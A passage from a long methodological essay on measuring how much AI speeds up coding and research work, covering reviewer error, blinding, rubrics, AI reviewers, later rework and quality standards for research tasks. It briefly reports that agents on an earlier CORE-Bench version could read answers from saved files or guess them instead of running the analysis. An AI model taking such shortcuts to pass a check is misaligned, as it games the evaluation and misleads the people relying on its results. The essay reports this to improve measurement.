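Reviewers may have been right to reject some of METR's 47 changes. When Cognition carefully audited solutions from real projects for FrontierCode 2.0, it often found overlooked cases, and one solution contained a security hole. The reference solution now differs from the version the project merged in 80% of the tasks. If some of METR's changes were indeed flawed, reviewers accept sound work more than 68% of the time.

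Rounds probably aren't independent either. A reviewer who asked for two changes and got them is likely to accept the result. If the second review always succeeded, there would be 0.32 extra rounds instead of 0.47, and the speedup would be 1.90. But a reviewer who dislikes the chosen approach may keep objecting.

Treating the two arms unequally distorts the result more. Suppose reviewers accept 68% of sound work written by hand and 50% of sound work written with AI, perhaps because the style is unfamiliar. The times are then 129.4 by hand and 80 with AI, and the speedup is 1.62.

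When AI-assisted work has more faults than hand-written work, reviewers who miss faults inflate the measured speedup. Suppose a task takes 120 minutes by hand and 60 minutes with AI before repairs, and 40% of the AI-assisted submissions contain a fault that takes 30 minutes to repair, while the hand-written ones contain none. If a reviewer catches every fault, repairs add 12 minutes to the average AI-assisted task, and the speedup is 120/72, or 1.67. If the reviewer catches half, repairs add only 6 minutes, and the measured speedup is 120/66, or 1.82.

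### Blinding and second reviewers

A blinded reviewer doesn't know which arm the work came from. Researchers can remove the labels that AI tools attach to commits and have a third party write each description in a standard form, but they can't remove every clue. METR notes that AI code often has a recognisable style, and that maintainers might have remembered the human changes from when their projects merged them. A study can ask reviewers to guess the arm after each decision. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has failed, though their decisions may still be fair.

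Blinding removes one reason for reviewers to treat the arms differently, but it doesn't make them more accurate. A second reviewer may help, depending on how the study combines the two verdicts. The next table assumes that each reviewer independently accepts 68% of sound work and 20% of faulty work, though the 20% is an invented figure.

| Rule for acceptance | Sound work accepted | Faulty work accepted | Speedup if all work is sound |
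|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 68% | 20% | 1.86 |
| Both must accept | 46% | 4% | 1.72 |
| Either may accept | 90% | 36% | 1.96 |

Each two-reviewer rule reduces one type of error but increases the other. Alternatively, the reviewers could discuss disagreements and settle them by pointing to a condition in the written standard. That should remove rejections based on taste, which neither voting rule can do. It takes more of the reviewers' time, but only when they disagree.

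Extra reviewers don't help if they all overlook the same thing. Three experts checked each SWE-bench Verified problem and still approved tests that later auditors found unfair. Reviewers can't easily foresee every correct solution that a test might reject, and the auditors had a better idea of where to look because they concentrated on problems that a strong model kept failing.

### Mixing in work of known quality

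Including previously merged human changes gave METR an easy way to measure how strict reviewers are. Without them, METR would have reported the 35-point gap and attributed all of it to the AI. However, dividing by 0.68 assumes that reviewers make the same mistakes on AI-written changes as on human ones.

Reviewers in an uplift study can judge the AI-assisted work and the human-written work from the other arm in random order. But researchers can't tell from that comparison how often reviewers are wrong, since nobody knows in advance which outputs are sound. To measure reviewer error, researchers can add code changes whose quality they have established independently, including some with deliberate faults, and calculate the share of sound changes that reviewers reject and the share of faulty changes they accept. Both the sound and the faulty sets should include AI-assisted work, because reviewers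 may find its faults harder or easier to spot.

### Written rubrics

A rubric breaks the decision into separate conditions, so a reviewer who rejects work has to name what is missing. Lu and colleagues describe an unusually thorough way to write one. The maintainer first acts as a lazy programmer and tries to pass with an incomplete solution, which exposes gaps in the rubric. Next, they write a valid solution that differs from the expected one, and relax the rubric if that solution fails. Finally, they write four solutions of different quality to check that the better ones score higher.

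Rubrics can still be too strict. One FrontierCode task asks for a new function that prints all warnings. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The user would see identical output, but the solution fails a blocker because the lines might separate if somebody later changed where warnings go. That objection is sensible from someone who will maintain the code for years, but a researcher who needs a script for one afternoon might not care, and applying the blocker to that researcher's work would inflate the repair time.

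*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) found that one condition in a rubric exposed a fault the tests had missed, while others in the same rubric required the reference solution's method or wrongly marked behaviour as lost. A rubric can therefore reject correct code, as a narrow test can. Conditions on what the code must do are safer than conditions on how it does it, unless the project requires a particular method.

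### AI reviewers checked against people

AI models can now review every output in a study, several times if necessary, for much less than people would charge, but it is hard to know how often they are wrong. Aggarwal and Hu measured this for judging whether tests are too strict, using 206 tasks already known to be fair or unfair from human audits and earlier results. Their two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, jointly flagged 89% of the unfair tasks and 4% of the fair ones. GPT-6.1 Sol alone wrongly flagged 18% of the fair tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 alone matched the pair, so the only benefit of using both was to guard against having picked the worse model.

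Known error rates make it possible to correct a total. If an AI reviewer detects a share $d$ of faulty outputs and wrongly flags a share $a$ of sound ones, then

$$\text{true share faulty} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - a}{d - a}.$$

The models flagged 23.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, so the corrected rate is (23.4 − 4)/(89 − 4), or 22.8%. The two rates are close because the two kinds of error almost cancel. The correction is only as accurate as the error rates, which Aggarwal and Hu measured on clear cases, where experts or agents agreed. The models probably make more mistakes on borderline tasks.

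Correctness may be harder to judge. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), AI models looked for incorrect patches that had passed the tests. Two people then examined 15 of the flagged patches without seeing the AI's verdicts. One judged 10 of them to be wrong, and the other 12. An AI reviewer with that record would send back a fair amount of correct work.

Some benchmarks limit what AI judges decide. *CWE-bench* (2026), a set of security repairs, used panels of AI judges to look for tests that were too lenient or too strict, and people reviewed the cases where the panel and the tests disagreed. The final score comes from the tests alone. FrontierCode uses ordinary tests for most behaviour and AI graders for matters such as readability.

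An uplift study could have an AI reviewer check every output, and have people who can't see its verdicts check a random sample from each arm. The sample should include outputs that the AI accepted as well as those it rejected, since otherwise nobody would find the faults it missed. The study should calculate the AI reviewer's error rate separately for each arm, because a combined rate would hide the problem if the reviewer is more lenient towards code written by a similar model.

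### Standards that change

METR notes that maintainers' standards may shift as AI agents write and review more of the code in their projects. Maintainers might stop caring about tidy code if only AI will edit it, or demand more tests because they no longer read every line. Such a shift does little harm within one study if both arms run over the same months. METR checked whether its maintainers became stricter or more lenient after seeing the same issue several times and found no sign of either.

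Comparisons between years are less reliable because the standard itself can change. Suppose a study counts a task as done when a maintainer merges the work, and finds a speedup of 1.2 one year and 1.6 the next. AI may have improved, or maintainers may have started to accept AI-assisted work that they used to send back. To check for a change in the standard, researchers can have reviewers judge the same set of old code changes in each study, mixed in with the new work. If the acceptance rate for the old set rises from 68% to 80%, the standard has loosened and the two speedups aren't directly comparable.

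Reviewers may also apply a different standard to work they know is AI-made. A maintainer who has dealt with many careless AI submissions might be more suspicious of the next one, while another might trust a tool that has served the project well. METR's study can't show the size or direction of this effect, because no reviewer saw the labels. Researchers could measure it by giving the same changes to different reviewers and showing the label to a random half of them.

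Whether to blind reviewers depends on what the study is meant to estimate. If maintainers examine AI-assisted work more closely, developers who use AI will face longer reviews, and a blinded study would leave out that extra time. A company that wants to know how soon its changes will be merged should therefore time ordinary review with the labels visible. But researchers estimating the speedup at constant quality need one standard for both arms, and blinded reviewers are more likely to apply it.

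## Counting rework after the work is accepted

Tests and reviewers can't catch a fault that shows up only in use. The bug fix in the opening example passed both, and three months later it failed on files from an old operating system. METR's early-2025 trial timed the changes that reviewers asked for but nothing after the merge. To count later rework, researchers have to keep track of finished tasks and add the time spent fixing each one to its original time.

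### Adding later work to the total

Let $T_a$ be the average time to acceptance in arm $a$, where 0 means without AI and 1 means with it. Let $n_{a,m}$ be the expected number of fixes per task in month $m$ after acceptance, and $c_{a,m}$ the average working time per fix. Over a follow-up period of $H$ months, the total time per task is

$$C_a(H) = T_a + \sum_{m=1}^{H} n_{a,m}\,c_{a,m},$$

and the speedup is $C_0(H)/C_1(H)$.

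Suppose that tasks take 120 minutes by hand and 60 minutes with AI, and that each later fix takes 60 minutes. The fix counts below are invented.

| Follow-up | Fixes per 100 tasks, without AI | Fixes per 100 tasks, with AI | Total minutes per task, without AI | Total minutes per task, with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 120 | 60 | 2.00 |
| 1 month | 5 | 20 | 123 | 72 | 1.71 |
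| 6 months | 10 | 40 | 126 | 84 | 1.50 |
| 12 months | 20 | 50 | 132 | 90 | 1.47 |

Between the sixth and twelfth months, both arms need six more minutes of rework per task. The speedup still falls slightly, because six minutes is a larger share of the AI-assisted arm's smaller total. If AI-assisted work came with better tests and needed fewer fixes, the speedup could rise with longer follow-up.

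Rework excludes faults that nobody fixes, whereas estimated repair time includes them. A study that has already added an estimated repair time for a fault shouldn't also add the rework on that fault.

### How long to follow up

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, tracked merged pull requests from five AI coding agents and looked for fixes in the next 30 days. Half of the fixes they found came within the first week. This result doesn't justify a short follow-up on its own, because a 30-day study can't show how many faults appear in the third month.

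*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) lists studies that followed merged agent code for anywhere from three days to a year.

The follow-up period should be long enough for people to use the output in the ways that would expose a fault. If a program's users get a new version every three months, a 30-day follow-up may end before any of them have run the new code. But a longer follow-up picks up more changes unrelated to the original task, and it delays the result. After a year, the AI tools in the study may be several versions out of date. A reasonable compromise is to choose one main period before the study starts and also report the speedup at a few earlier points.

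The period should run from each task's own acceptance date. If it ended on the same date for every task, faults would have more time to appear in the arm that finished sooner. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues left out merges that were less than 30 days old when their data ended, which reduced their sample from 6,774 agent pull requests to 4,505. The survival methods described earlier can include such partly observed tasks.

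### Linking a fix to the original task

A later change to the same file may be a repair, a new feature or a coincidence. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues first looked for later pull requests that were labelled as fixes in the dataset and changed at least one of the same files, ignoring routine files such as change logs. They found at least one such candidate for 22.9% of agent merges. They then used an AI model, calibrated on a sample labelled by two people, to check whether each candidate corrected something the original change had introduced. For 4.5% of merges, a fix passed this check, so counting candidates would have overstated the number of merges needing a fix about fivefold.

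The check makes mistakes too. A person reviewed 60 of the fixes the model had confirmed and found that 54 were genuine. The method also misses repairs made in a different file and faults that nobody reported.

Automatic tracing has similar problems. A standard method, SZZ, finds the earlier commit that last changed the lines a fix alters. Rahman and colleagues cite work in which SZZ's results changed for 6% to 13% of fixes when researchers switched only the program that compares two versions of a file.

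Because the tasks in an uplift study are known in advance, researchers can number each one and ask anyone who later corrects the output to record the task number and the minutes spent. Someone who doesn't know whether AI was used on the task can settle unclear cases, using a written rule that separates corrections from new requirements. The rule should also cover how to divide the minutes when one fix repairs faults from two tasks.

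Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also compared agents with people over the same months and found that 3.68% of agent merges and 2.34% of human merges had a confirmed fix within 30 days. Within the same projects, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). These figures measure rework, but tasks were not assigned at random, so the agents may have received different kinds of work. The merges also date from the first half of 2025, so they are weak evidence about current agents.

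The researchers counted fixes without timing them, so their figures don't give a speedup. They do suggest that such fixes add little time on average. The two groups differ by 1.34 fixed merges per hundred. If each fixed merge needed only one fix, and fixes took equally long in both groups, a fix would have to take about 25 hours to cancel a saving of 20 minutes per task. Faults that take longer than a month to appear could add more rework.

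### Rework by people the study doesn't time

The person who saves time with AI may not be the one who does the rework. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that people opened 27.4% of the fixes to agent merges. The agent that had made the original change opened 69.6%, but a person may still have had to notice the fault, instruct the agent and check the result.

When Rahman and colleagues counted all later modifications to agent code, not only fixes, they found that people made most of them under every definition they tried. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found the extra rework on AI-assisted code falls mostly on experienced core developers.

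Time spent on rework goes unrecorded if the developers who do it aren't in the study, and may be counted in the wrong arm if they are. Suppose one developer finishes a task with AI in 60 minutes. Another developer, whose own task takes 120 minutes without AI, spends a further 30 minutes dealing with a fault in the first one's code. If the second developer logs all 150 minutes under their own task, the measured speedup is 150/60, or 2.5. Adding the 30 minutes to the task that caused the rework gives 120/90, or 1.33. Researchers should assign rework to the original task, whoever does it.

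### Why changed lines are a poor substitute

Many studies avoid tracing fixes by measuring how long new lines of code stay unchanged, which a project's history records automatically. In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) collected about 110,000 pull requests and found that agents' code changed more after submission than people's did. This measure is an imperfect guide to faults, since successful code often changes as people build on it and faulty code that nobody runs can stay the same for years.

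The results also depend heavily on the analysis. Rahman and colleagues followed 854,139 lines from 215 projects and analysed them in 88 ways. When they counted each line as independent evidence, 15 of the 22 analyses of Devin, an autonomous agent, showed that its code was modified sooner than human code. But lines in the same project often change together, because one commit can rewrite hundreds of them. Once the researchers allowed for this, only three of the 22 analyses still showed a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. Code from more closely supervised agents, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code.

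Sorting the changes by purpose would help if it could be done reliably. Rahman and colleagues checked two sorting methods against labels assigned by people, using a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect. AI models scored about 0.7, which is roughly the level of agreement between two people. Rules based on keywords such as "fix" scored 0.38, and only their results suggested that people change Devin's code for different reasons than they change human-written code.

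### A randomised test of later work

*Echoes of AI* directly measured how long later work took. In its first phase, developers added a feature to a small Java program for finding recipes, producing 39 valid versions with AI and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of these versions and extended it without AI.

The 30.7% shorter median time with AI comes from the first phase, in which the researchers did not randomise access to AI. They gave it to people who already used and liked it, and not to the others. The AI group also contained more Java beginners. The saving may be real, but the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from differences between the groups.

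The second phase was randomised. Developers took a median of 136 minutes to extend AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend the other code. The 37-minute difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56), and its 95% confidence interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code.

That interval is too wide to show that the two kinds of code are equally good. Suppose the first task takes 150 minutes by hand and AI saves 46 of them. The trial is compatible with the next developer needing 38 minutes longer, which would leave a saving of only 8 minutes, and a second such delay would turn that into a loss. It is also compatible with the next developer needing 90 minutes less, which would bring the total saving to 136 minutes.

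The trial was also smaller than planned, with 75 developers in the second phase instead of 128. That gave it only a 57% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. To show that two kinds of code are practically equal, researchers must name the largest difference they would ignore, say 10 minutes either way, and then get an interval that fits inside that range. The trial's interval is 128 minutes wide, and narrowing it to 20 minutes would take about 40 times as many developers.

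The times were rough because nearly half the participants across both phases didn't work in one sitting, and the researchers replaced 67 recorded times with the developers' own estimates, to the nearest half hour. Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase submitted a valid solution. If awkward code made some of the others give up, the medians don't reflect their difficulties.

The experiment found no clear sign that AI-assisted code is harder to extend, but it can't rule out that such code is moderately harder to extend, especially in a larger program or with newer tools. It took place in late 2024, before autonomous agents were common, and the original program had only about 2,500 lines.

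### Developers who understand less of their own code

Two developers can submit identical programs and still differ in how well they could repair them. Nobody could detect this by inspecting the output.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised trial for Anthropic. They gave 52 developers 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic reports average scores of 50% for those who had used AI and 67% for those who hadn't (p = 0.01), with the largest gap on questions about finding errors.

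The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. That figure may understate the time saved, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

In the formula, poorer understanding would raise $c_{1,m}$, the time per fix. If each fix to AI-assisted work took 80 minutes instead of 60, the 12-month speedup in the earlier table would fall from 1.47 to 132/100, or 1.32. The trial doesn't show that this happens, because participants took the quiz right after the task and nobody repaired anything later. A developer who can still use AI for the repair may also need less understanding.

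How people used the assistant may also matter. The four who had it write everything took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven others asked it only about concepts, took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the difference may reflect the people more than the method.

### More code, but not clearly more finished work

Rework can also reduce how much an organisation finishes, even when nobody times it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied the code, task and calendar records of 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared changes in output at firms that adopted AI tools with changes over the same period at firms that adopted them later or not at all.

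After firms adopted coding agents, they produced 30% more lines of code, 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes for revision. The number of issues that firms resolved did not rise detectably, and the estimates rule out an increase above 12%. Resolving an issue requires the finished code to be in use. Chen and Stratton also checked whether issues had become larger, using a model that predicts how long each would take, and found no sign that they had.

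They attribute the gap to a bottleneck in code review. Individual tasks may still have become faster, since the result doesn't rule out an increase of up to 12% and firms may be limited by things other than coding. The result is also observational, so the estimates would be wrong if early adopters were already on a different trend.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern in separate data. Developers using AI increased their coding activity by up to 180% but released only 30% more software, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Human work later in the process limited the increase in releases. These figures reflect unfinished or delayed work as well as rework, so they can't give the missing minutes in the formula.

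### Warnings and complexity in open-source projects

Two studies of open-source projects looked for signs of future rework in the code itself. Both counted warnings from static analysis, in which a program scans code for suspicious patterns without running it. They also measured complexity, a score that rises as the paths through the code become harder to follow.

He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, compared 806 projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, used much the same method to study coding agents. They separated 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool from 117 that had already used AI editors.

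| Change after adoption | Cursor | Agent as first AI tool | Agent after AI editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added per month | 3 to 5 times as many in the first month, no gain after two months | 77% more | 6% fewer |
| Static-analysis warnings | 30% more | 18% more | 19% more |
| Code complexity | 41% higher | 35% higher | 43% higher |

The estimates in the last column are the least certain. The changes in lines and warnings could be due to chance, and those projects already had higher complexity than the comparison group two months before adopting agents. Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences concerning because they suggest that the adopting projects and their matches weren't fully comparable.

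Warnings and complexity are not rework, because a warning may concern a harmless habit and a complicated function may never need changing again. Raw counts also grow with the amount of code. *Beyond Bug Fixes* examined 1,210 bug fixes by agents and found that differences between agents in the number of quality problems largely disappeared after adjusting for how much code each had changed.

In He and colleagues' statistical model, projects that accumulated more warnings and complexity later added code more slowly. This makes it plausible that these problems slow later work, but the evidence is observational, and slower growth in lines of code could have other causes. Researchers can't convert a 41% rise in complexity into minutes of rework, so they should report such measures separately from the speedup.

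### Cheaper repairs and better instructions

If AI speeds up writing code, it may also speed up fixing faults. Agents already opened most of the confirmed fixes to agent merges in the 2025 data, and newer agents are much more capable. If they cut the human time for every fix to AI-assisted work by three quarters, 12 months of rework on AI-assisted tasks in the example would fall from 30 minutes to 7.5, and the speedup would rise from 1.47 to 1.96.

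In that calculation, AI repairs only the work it helped to write. If agents repair the handmade work just as efficiently, its rework falls from 12 minutes to 3, and the speedup is 123/67.5, or 1.82. Researchers therefore have to decide whether people in the AI-disallowed arm may use AI for later fixes. A study that forbids this measures the gain over a world without AI, while one that allows it measures the gain from using AI for the original task when AI is available for repairs anyway.

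Easier repair is a good reason not to project today's rework effort far into the future. But finding a fault still takes effort, and the fault can do harm before anyone notices it.

Projects may also be able to prevent some rework. Many now store instruction files for AI tools, with content such as coding standards and rules for the agent. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues reanalysed the projects from Agarwal's study, comparing those with and without such files. Where an agent was the first AI tool, complexity rose by 53% in projects without the files and 27% in projects with them. Warnings rose 1.7 times as much without them. Agents raised the number of commits by 28% to 38% with or without the files, so the smaller decline in quality didn't come with an obvious loss of speed.

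Careful teams may be more likely both to write instruction files for agents and to keep their code tidy, so the researchers call their findings "hypothesis-generating." A project could test whether the files themselves help by giving them to agents on a random half of its AI-assisted tasks, then recording how many minutes people later spend correcting the work from each half.

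## Timing research work that has no test suite or merge decision

Most research doesn't end in a pull request, and someone who analyses a dataset usually decides alone when the analysis is done. To hold quality fixed, a study therefore has to set its own criterion for when the work is finished.

Suppose an economist wants to know whether a training programme raised wages. The analysis joins a list of 4,000 participants to a file of tax records, but 600 people appear twice in the tax file, so the joined data has 4,600 rows. The code still runs, the table looks plausible and the summary describes it correctly. Working by hand, the economist would have noticed the extra rows and spent an hour finding out why. With AI, the report is ready in 30 minutes and nobody checks the row count. If timing stops when the report is complete, the hour not spent investigating the error is counted as time saved.

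When AI does all the work, it often produces complete reports with serious faults. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out whole social science studies on four datasets, ranging from UK health records to population registers from Qing-dynasty China. In 100 runs, the model wrote its own analysis code and moved from stage to stage without human checks. Every run produced a complete output, but expert reviewers found at least one critical failure in 72% of them. In another 100 runs, fixed programs handled the data and the estimation, and a person had to approve the research question, the causal reasoning and the decision to publish. The share of runs with a critical failure fell to 16%.

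If somebody had to redo every failed study by hand, the speedup couldn't exceed 1.4 times (1/0.72) without the checks or 6.3 times (1/0.16) with them. That calculation assumes people working alone never fail, which the experiment didn't test. It also favors the checked runs, because a person could end one by refusing approval, and a timed study would have to count the time already spent on it. The 16% failure rate depends on which defects count as critical, since reviewers found the causal reasoning credible in only 65% of the checked runs.

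A workable standard depends on the kind of output.

| Output | It looks finished when | It may still be wrong because | A workable standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of a paper | the original code runs | the number comes from a saved file or a different sample | a fresh run gives the published number |
| Data analysis | there is a table and a summary of it | the worker duplicated rows or chose an unsuitable statistical test | the worker finds errors that the researchers already know about, or matches an answer key |
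| Experiment | the run ends and gives a score | the method has already seen the test data | the method reaches a set score on unseen data |
| Written result | the draft has every section | the conclusions go beyond the evidence | experts who don't know the arm score it above a set level |

### Matching a published number

Reproducing a paper here means rerunning its analysis on the same data to check whether the result is the same. This task has the clearest end point because the paper gives the result to match. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines CORE-Bench, a set of such tasks for AI agents, and reports a small randomised uplift study with people.

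Five of the paper's authors served as evaluators. They tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 published papers, half from machine learning and half from social science. These results included a model's accuracy (79.20%) and the number of dialogues in a training set (8,438). Each evaluator attempted ten different papers, five with AI and five without, for a total of 50 sessions. In the AI sessions, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4.

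Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it, after adjusting for the paper and the evaluator (the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.8). For 18 of the 20 papers, at least one attempt matched the published result. Attempts on one of the other two produced only results that didn't match, and attempts on the other produced no usable result. These counts combine sessions with and without AI, so they don't show whether people matched more results with AI or without it.

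Five of the 25 sessions without AI hit the study's three-hour limit, and none of the sessions with AI did. Nadgir and colleagues infer that the true speedup is probably larger than the measured one, since the limit cut short only manual work. If those five sessions would have taken six hours each, the estimated speedup would rise to about 2.4. Failed AI attempts bias the estimate in the other direction. The paper that gave no usable result had at least one attempt with AI, as every paper did, and that attempt must have ended within three hours, so it counted as a fairly short session. Only one or two of the 25 AI sessions can have been of this kind, so the effect is probably small.

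The 2.11 figure compares session lengths, not human effort. In 19 of the 25 AI sessions, the agent did everything after the initial setup, so the evaluators' working time may have fallen by much more than half. The evaluators also knew which arm they were in and would publish on the question they were studying, which could have affected how hard they worked in each arm.

A numerical match needs a tolerance because some programs give slightly different results each time. If a result didn't match the published figure to every decimal place given, evaluators had to run the code twice more and calculate a 95% prediction interval. With three runs, that interval extends about five standard deviations either side of the mean, so runs of 77%, 78% and 79% would give an interval from 73% to 83%. This is a sensible allowance for chance, but it accepts a wider range of results when the runs vary more.

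Someone can report a matching number without running the analysis. In 20 of the 45 tasks in an earlier version of CORE-Bench, an agent could get the answer from files that were already in the folder. In one task, the agent had to give the label of the blue line in a plot, which it could guess from the plotting program's default colour order. Researchers can prevent most of these shortcuts by deleting saved results and requiring a log of a fresh run.

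The published number may be wrong. In *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*, Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026) cite a 2010 paper by the economists Reinhart and Rogoff that linked high public debt to much lower growth. A graduate student later traced the headline result partly to a spreadsheet error. Someone who did the analysis correctly would not have matched the published figure, because matching it exactly required repeating the error.

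Kubota and colleagues built a system that tries to reproduce a paper's results without human help, and tested it on a 1996 sociology paper. A language model reads the paper, writes new analysis code and runs it. It then scores how closely the results match the published tables, from 0 to 100, and revises the code until the score reaches 95 or the attempts run out. Writing new code is harder than rerunning the original code, but the system has the published results throughout, much as a programmer has visible tests. It could reach 95 by choosing a sample that happens to give the right coefficients. Nobody did the same task by hand, so a speedup can't be calculated from this test.

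### Matching conclusions, and remembering hours

Sometimes a repeated study can't match the original numbers because it runs on different equipment. In *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed*, Thareja, Ruth and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to repeat studies in computer networking, molecular dynamics and genomics on FABRIC, a network of research computers. They judged the new results by whether they supported the original conclusions. The molecular dynamics study had originally run on graphics processors and now ran on ordinary ones, so its speeds were not comparable. Its main conclusion, that moving data limits how well the program scales, still held.

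Judging conclusions takes expertise. In the genomics work, the AI at first ran analyses on reduced datasets, which made the results statistically meaningless. It also chose unsuitable tests until a biologist corrected it. Thareja and colleagues think that without an expert, people would probably have accepted several such errors as valid.

They report that AI cut the effort by a factor of four to six.

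| Study | Hours with AI | Hours without AI, as the researchers recalled them | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networking | 12 | 70 | 5.8 |
| Molecular dynamics | 6 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Genomics | 10 | 60 | 6.0 |

The manual hours are the researchers' recollections of similar past work, and nobody did these reproductions by hand. The researchers say the result is "not a measured speedup". If they overestimated the manual hours by 50%, the correct overall ratio would be 3.7 instead of 5.5.

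The quality of the outputs is also uncertain. Part of the networking work remained unfinished, and the genomics results fully supported only six of the original paper's eight conclusions, partly because some data was missing. If the remembered projects were complete, the estimate compares whole jobs done by hand with partial jobs done with AI. Nadgir and colleagues measured a much lower factor, 2.11, but on different tasks, so the gap can't be attributed to faulty memory alone.

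### Finding errors that the researchers already know about

Researchers can reproduce a study's results without noticing a mistake in its analysis. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) measured both reproduction success and error detection in *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*. At seven events in 2024, they randomly divided 288 researchers into 103 teams and gave each team a published social science study with its data and code. The organisers had already found coding errors in these studies but had not disclosed them.

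Teams had seven hours to reproduce a few results, look for errors and propose two further checks of the findings. Human-only teams couldn't use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4 and later GPT-4o, as much as they liked. AI-led teams weren't allowed to read the article or the code themselves and had to work through ChatGPT.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
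| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 79 | 92 | 175 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.36 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Average minutes to the first major error | 147 | 129 | 192 |

The times cover only teams that completed the reproduction. Judged by reproduction alone, AI assistance made little difference. AI-assisted teams took longer on average but had a slightly shorter median time (72 minutes versus 78), and chance could easily explain either difference.

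The results for errors were much less favourable to AI. AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as human-only teams (p = 0.017), where a major error was one that could in principle affect the study's claims, such as a mistake in a main variable. Yet if timing had stopped at the first major error, AI would have appeared to speed up the work by a factor of 1.14, because the AI-assisted teams that found one found it slightly sooner. That difference could be chance, but it shows how timing work to a low standard can make the less thorough group look faster.

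Brodeur and colleagues suggest that teams may have followed ChatGPT's advice without looking further. AI-assisted teams that sent fewer prompts found more errors but were less likely to reproduce the results. Teams chose how much to use AI, so this doesn't show that heavier use caused either difference. The shortfall in major errors found appeared only among teams that used the statistics program Stata, not among those that used R.

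These were chat models from 2024, far behind current agents. The CORE-Bench study suggests that AI now speeds up reproduction considerably. It didn't measure whether people noticed mistakes in the papers they reproduced, so it can't show whether the deficit in error-finding has also disappeared.

Researchers who use known errors as a quality standard need a way to tell when the worker has met it. The worker doesn't know how many errors there are, so someone else has to score each report as it arrives and stop the clock once it includes, say, two of the three known major errors. Alternatively, the study can fix the time and compare how many errors people find, as Brodeur and colleagues did. Either way, it should penalise false alarms, because AI can list 40 suspicions in a minute and some will be right, but a person still has to investigate the rest.

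### Scoring accuracy against an answer key

When the task is to extract facts from documents, researchers can measure time and accuracy together. Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) did this in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*. They had 13 clinical trial coordinators fill in spreadsheets about two trial protocols, the long documents that set out how a trial will run. For one protocol, each coordinator started from an empty spreadsheet. For the other, the coordinator checked and corrected answers that an AI system based mainly on GPT-4o mini had filled in.

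The average time was 168 minutes by hand and 121 with AI, a speedup of 1.39 times. The medians were 150 and 90 minutes. Accuracy was higher with AI in five of the six categories of information, and the unweighted average across categories was 73 points out of 100 with AI and 65 without. Most of the difference came from definitions of adverse events, which scored 76 with AI and 46 without. People working by hand often left fields blank when the information was hard to find.

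The AI-assisted work was both faster and better, but the speedup at equal quality is probably slightly below 1.39, because the remaining repairs would add proportionally slightly more to its shorter working time. If the standard is a perfect score and each missing point takes one minute to supply, the manual spreadsheets need another 35 minutes and the AI-assisted ones another 27. The totals are then 203 and 148 minutes, which gives a speedup of 1.37. If points take longer to supply, the speedup falls further, but never below 1.30, as long as a missing point takes equally long to supply in both arms.

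The accuracy scores may favour AI. GPT-5 made the answer key by choosing between or combining one human-written and two AI-written sets of answers, and people reviewed a sample of its decisions. GPT-4o then graded the spreadsheets and was instructed not to penalise harmless extra detail. Both steps could reward the long answers that AI tends to give. The coordinators also reported their own times, and the researchers work for the company that makes the system. A more convincing trial would have specialists write the key from the protocols alone and grade the answers without knowing which arm they came from.

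### Reaching a score on unseen data

Many machine learning experiments aim to make a model better at some task, so a study can stop timing when the model reaches a set score. The score has to come from data that neither the worker nor the AI has seen, because a model can do well on familiar examples by memorising them.

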